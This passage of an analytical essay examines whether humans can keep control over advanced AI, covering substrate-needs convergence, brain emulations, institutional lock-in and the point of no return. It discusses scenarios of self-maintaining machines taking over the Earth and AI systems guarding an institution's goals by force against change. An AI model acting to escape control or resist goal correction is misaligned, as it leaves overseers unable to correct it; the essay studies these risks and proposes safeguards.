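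Another reader objected that engineers already run very complicated systems with few failures. Engineers can add backups and safety margins so that small errors cancel out instead of building up, and the reader expected a superintelligent AI to be even better at this. Defenders answered that backups work for aircraft software because it doesn't keep rewriting itself, while learning machinery would change all the time. They also mentioned the Boeing airliner that lost a door panel in flight despite the company's many safety procedures.

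*Lenses of Control* adds that making a machine work as intended is different from managing its effects on the world. Engineers are good at preventing jets from crashing but have put much less effort into steering how air travel affects society. The inventors of the plough wanted more food, but they also helped bring about large armies and wealthy elites.

Yet people can sometimes correct an effect that nobody foresaw. The chemists who developed CFCs for refrigerators around 1930 didn't know that these gases would damage the ozone layer. Countries agreed in 1987 to restrict them, and the ozone layer is recovering. Petillo answers such cases by arguing that people protect the environment because they depend on it, whereas machines wouldn't depend on it. That difference affects what machines would have reason to protect, but it doesn't show that they would be unable to protect the environment.

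An AI that cared about people would have such a reason. One reader compared it to a villager who has been bitten by a werewolf and learns that he will soon kill everyone he loves. Just as the villager would rather die first, a loyal AI that understood the theory would shut itself down. A defender of the theory replied that this assumes the AI stays loyal long enough to act. But the theory describes a gradual change, which should leave a loyal AI plenty of time. A better reply is that if one AI shuts itself down, its competitors will take its place. An AI that is the only one to restrain itself has the same problem as a lender who is the only one to keep her loan officers.

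Machines might instead agree to stay off most of the Earth and use the rest of the solar system. Ellen doubts this because competing machines don't make decisions as a group, and even a small minority that stayed could be fatal to people. But the agreement wouldn't need every machine to comply willingly if the majority could police the minority. Human societies survive having some dishonest members because the honest ones can usually stop them.

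The theory therefore falls well short of proving that control is impossible. It does give a good reason to worry about machines that could survive without people, since the argument applies only once machines can do that. If people still had to make some essential part, the machines would have a reason to keep them alive.

### Moving minds onto machines

If machines outcompete people because they run on faster hardware, people could try to move to that hardware themselves. Robin Hanson's *The Age of Em* (2016) imagines a world of "ems", computer emulations of particular people's brains that think and act as those people would. Nobody has made one. In 2024 researchers published a map of the connections in a fruit fly's brain, which has about 140,000 neurons. A human brain has about 86 billion, and emulating it would take much more than a map of its connections.

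An em could remove the manual lender's biggest disadvantage, which is slowness. Hanson expects a typical em to think about a thousand times as fast as a person. At that speed, an em loan officer would need 1.2 seconds for an application that takes a person 20 minutes, and could finish the day's 1,000 applications in 20 minutes. A mind with human judgment could then review every loan without making customers wait.

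But an em is also easy to copy. If an em's work earns $10 an hour and its hardware costs $1 an hour, anyone who owns a copy can profit by making another. More copies compete for the same work until the wage falls to little more than $1 an hour. An em who wants to spend one day in seven on leisure still has to pay for its hardware that day, so it must charge about 17% more an hour than an em who always works. Selection would be severe, and Hanson expects most ems to be copies of a few hundred unusually productive people. He doesn't think their lives would have to be miserable, since an em needn't feel hunger or pain.

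In "The Future of Human Evolution" (2004), Nick Bostrom considered where such selection might end. Uploaded minds might replace parts of themselves with more efficient modules until they still did the work but were no longer conscious. Or they might remain conscious but lose their interest in games, art and friendship, because minds without such interests get more done. Bostrom noted that some of these activities can help people compete, for example by impressing others, but nothing guarantees that they always will. He thought that only a singleton, meaning one decision-maker at the highest level, could control evolution in the long run.

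Uploading would therefore let human minds compete again without giving them control over the competition. For that, they would also need an enforceable limit on copying, or a minimum income that let an em survive without working. Ems could only adopt either measure together, and they might find that as hard to organise as people do.

Enhancement, such as a brain implant that improves memory, would be a smaller step, but competition could make it hard to refuse. In the discussion of his nine steps, Petillo wrote, "Technology that is adaptive becomes obligate", meaning that everyone has to use it or be left behind. An implant also leaves the biological brain in place, and the brain could become the slowest part of the combination. Ellen notes that people can't grow their brains beyond their skulls, while an AI can run on more computers.

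Whether the terms are acceptable depends on more than the price. An employer that owns the hardware can switch off an em who disagrees with it. If scanning destroys the brain, a person who becomes an em cannot go back. Philosophers also disagree about whether an em would be the same person as the original. Someone who thinks it would be a different person would not expect creating one to give her any control over her own future.

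### Institutions that could last for millions of years

Hanson and Bostrom worry that competition could change minds against their will. In *AGI and Lock-In* (2022), Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman describe the opposite danger, that a society's rulers could prevent any further change. They argue that advanced AI could let an institution pursue the same goals for millions of years, perhaps much longer.

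Human institutions change partly because their leaders die and their successors interpret the old rules differently. An AI-run institution could store detailed descriptions of its founders' goals, along with AI systems that understand them, and consult the originals whenever it had to decide a new case. It also wouldn't need officials and soldiers who might disobey.

Digital storage can preserve an institution's goals much more reliably than tradition can. A single file with a 1% chance of damage each year lasts about a century on average. Suppose the institution keeps five copies, compares them every year, and repairs any damaged ones to match the majority. It loses the original only if at least three copies are damaged in the same year. If the failures are independent, the chance of this is about 1 in 100,000 in any given year. The repairs can't correct a mistake in the original goals,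 because all five copies contain it.

Cold Takes' *Weak point in “most important century”* names lock-in as one of the weakest points in the blog's own case that this may be the most important century in history, and calls the blog's main discussion of it "pretty hand-wavy". Finnveden and colleagues later described a more detailed mechanism, but it depends on someone being able to give AI systems the intended goals and on the systems keeping those goals as they learn. Keeping them is hard while AI models have no separate part that contains their aims.

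The strongest forms of substrate needs convergence and permanent lock-in can't both be right. If step 5 is true and no system can protect its goals against evolution, then no AI-run institution can pursue its founders' goals for a million years. People could still face either danger, but evidence for one weakens the case for the other.

This kind of lock-in also requires serious competition to end, because otherwise a rival that adapts could overtake an institution that refuses to change. The risk is therefore greater in a world that has stopped the race by creating a very powerful authority than in one that is still racing.

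### The point of no return

The point of no return is the last moment at which people can still change course, and it may pass long before anyone sees harm. The automated lender in the example loses its ability to return to manual lending after 8.7 years. If its software works well until year 12, its customers are satisfied for more than three years after that point, and its owners may believe that they can still go back whenever they like.

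How early a warning must come depends on how long the repair takes. Suppose training new officers takes four years and the lender can survive for six months without its software. It would have to start training three and a half years before the software fails, so if its monitoring gave one year's warning, that would be two and a half years too late. Training may also take longer as the people who could teach the job retire.

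An organisation should therefore measure both how well its AI works and how long it would take to return to working without it. Sánchez recommends measuring how clinicians perform with and without AI. A lender could similarly run part of its business without AI for a week each year, as hospitals test their emergency generators.

There is often no sharp point at which people become locked out. A society that lost a skill might recover it from books and recordings, and AI could help to teach it. Going back would then become gradually harder, and people could reasonably disagree about when it had become too hard. But no later effort can undo extinction or the destruction of a scanned brain.

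| What people want to do | What prevents it | Kind of obstacle | What keeps it possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give work back to people | Too few trained staff | Cost and time | A minimum staff that handles real cases |
| Change AI suppliers | Software and records that fit only one system | Cost | Common formats and a second supplier already doing some of the work |
| Stop self-maintaining machines from taking over the Earth | Machines that can grow and defend themselves without people | Force at first, then physical damage | Human control over an essential part of their production |
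| Return to a human body after uploading | A scan that destroyed the brain | Physical | A scan that leaves the brain intact |
| Change the goals of an AI-run institution | AI systems that protect those goals | Force | Rules that expire, and human officials who can refuse orders |

Force can prevent a change that neither cost nor physics would prevent. For example, rewriting a file that contains an institution's goals is cheap and physically easy, but an institution with a loyal AI army may not let anyone near the file. More money wouldn't help people who had already lost control of the army.

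Most of these safeguards could put whoever adopts them at a disadvantage to competitors who don't. A country that keeps people in its chip factories, for example, may produce fewer chips than one that doesn't. Regulators already require banks to hold spare capital, even though this costs money in normal years, and they could require every lender to keep enough trained staff to operate without AI.
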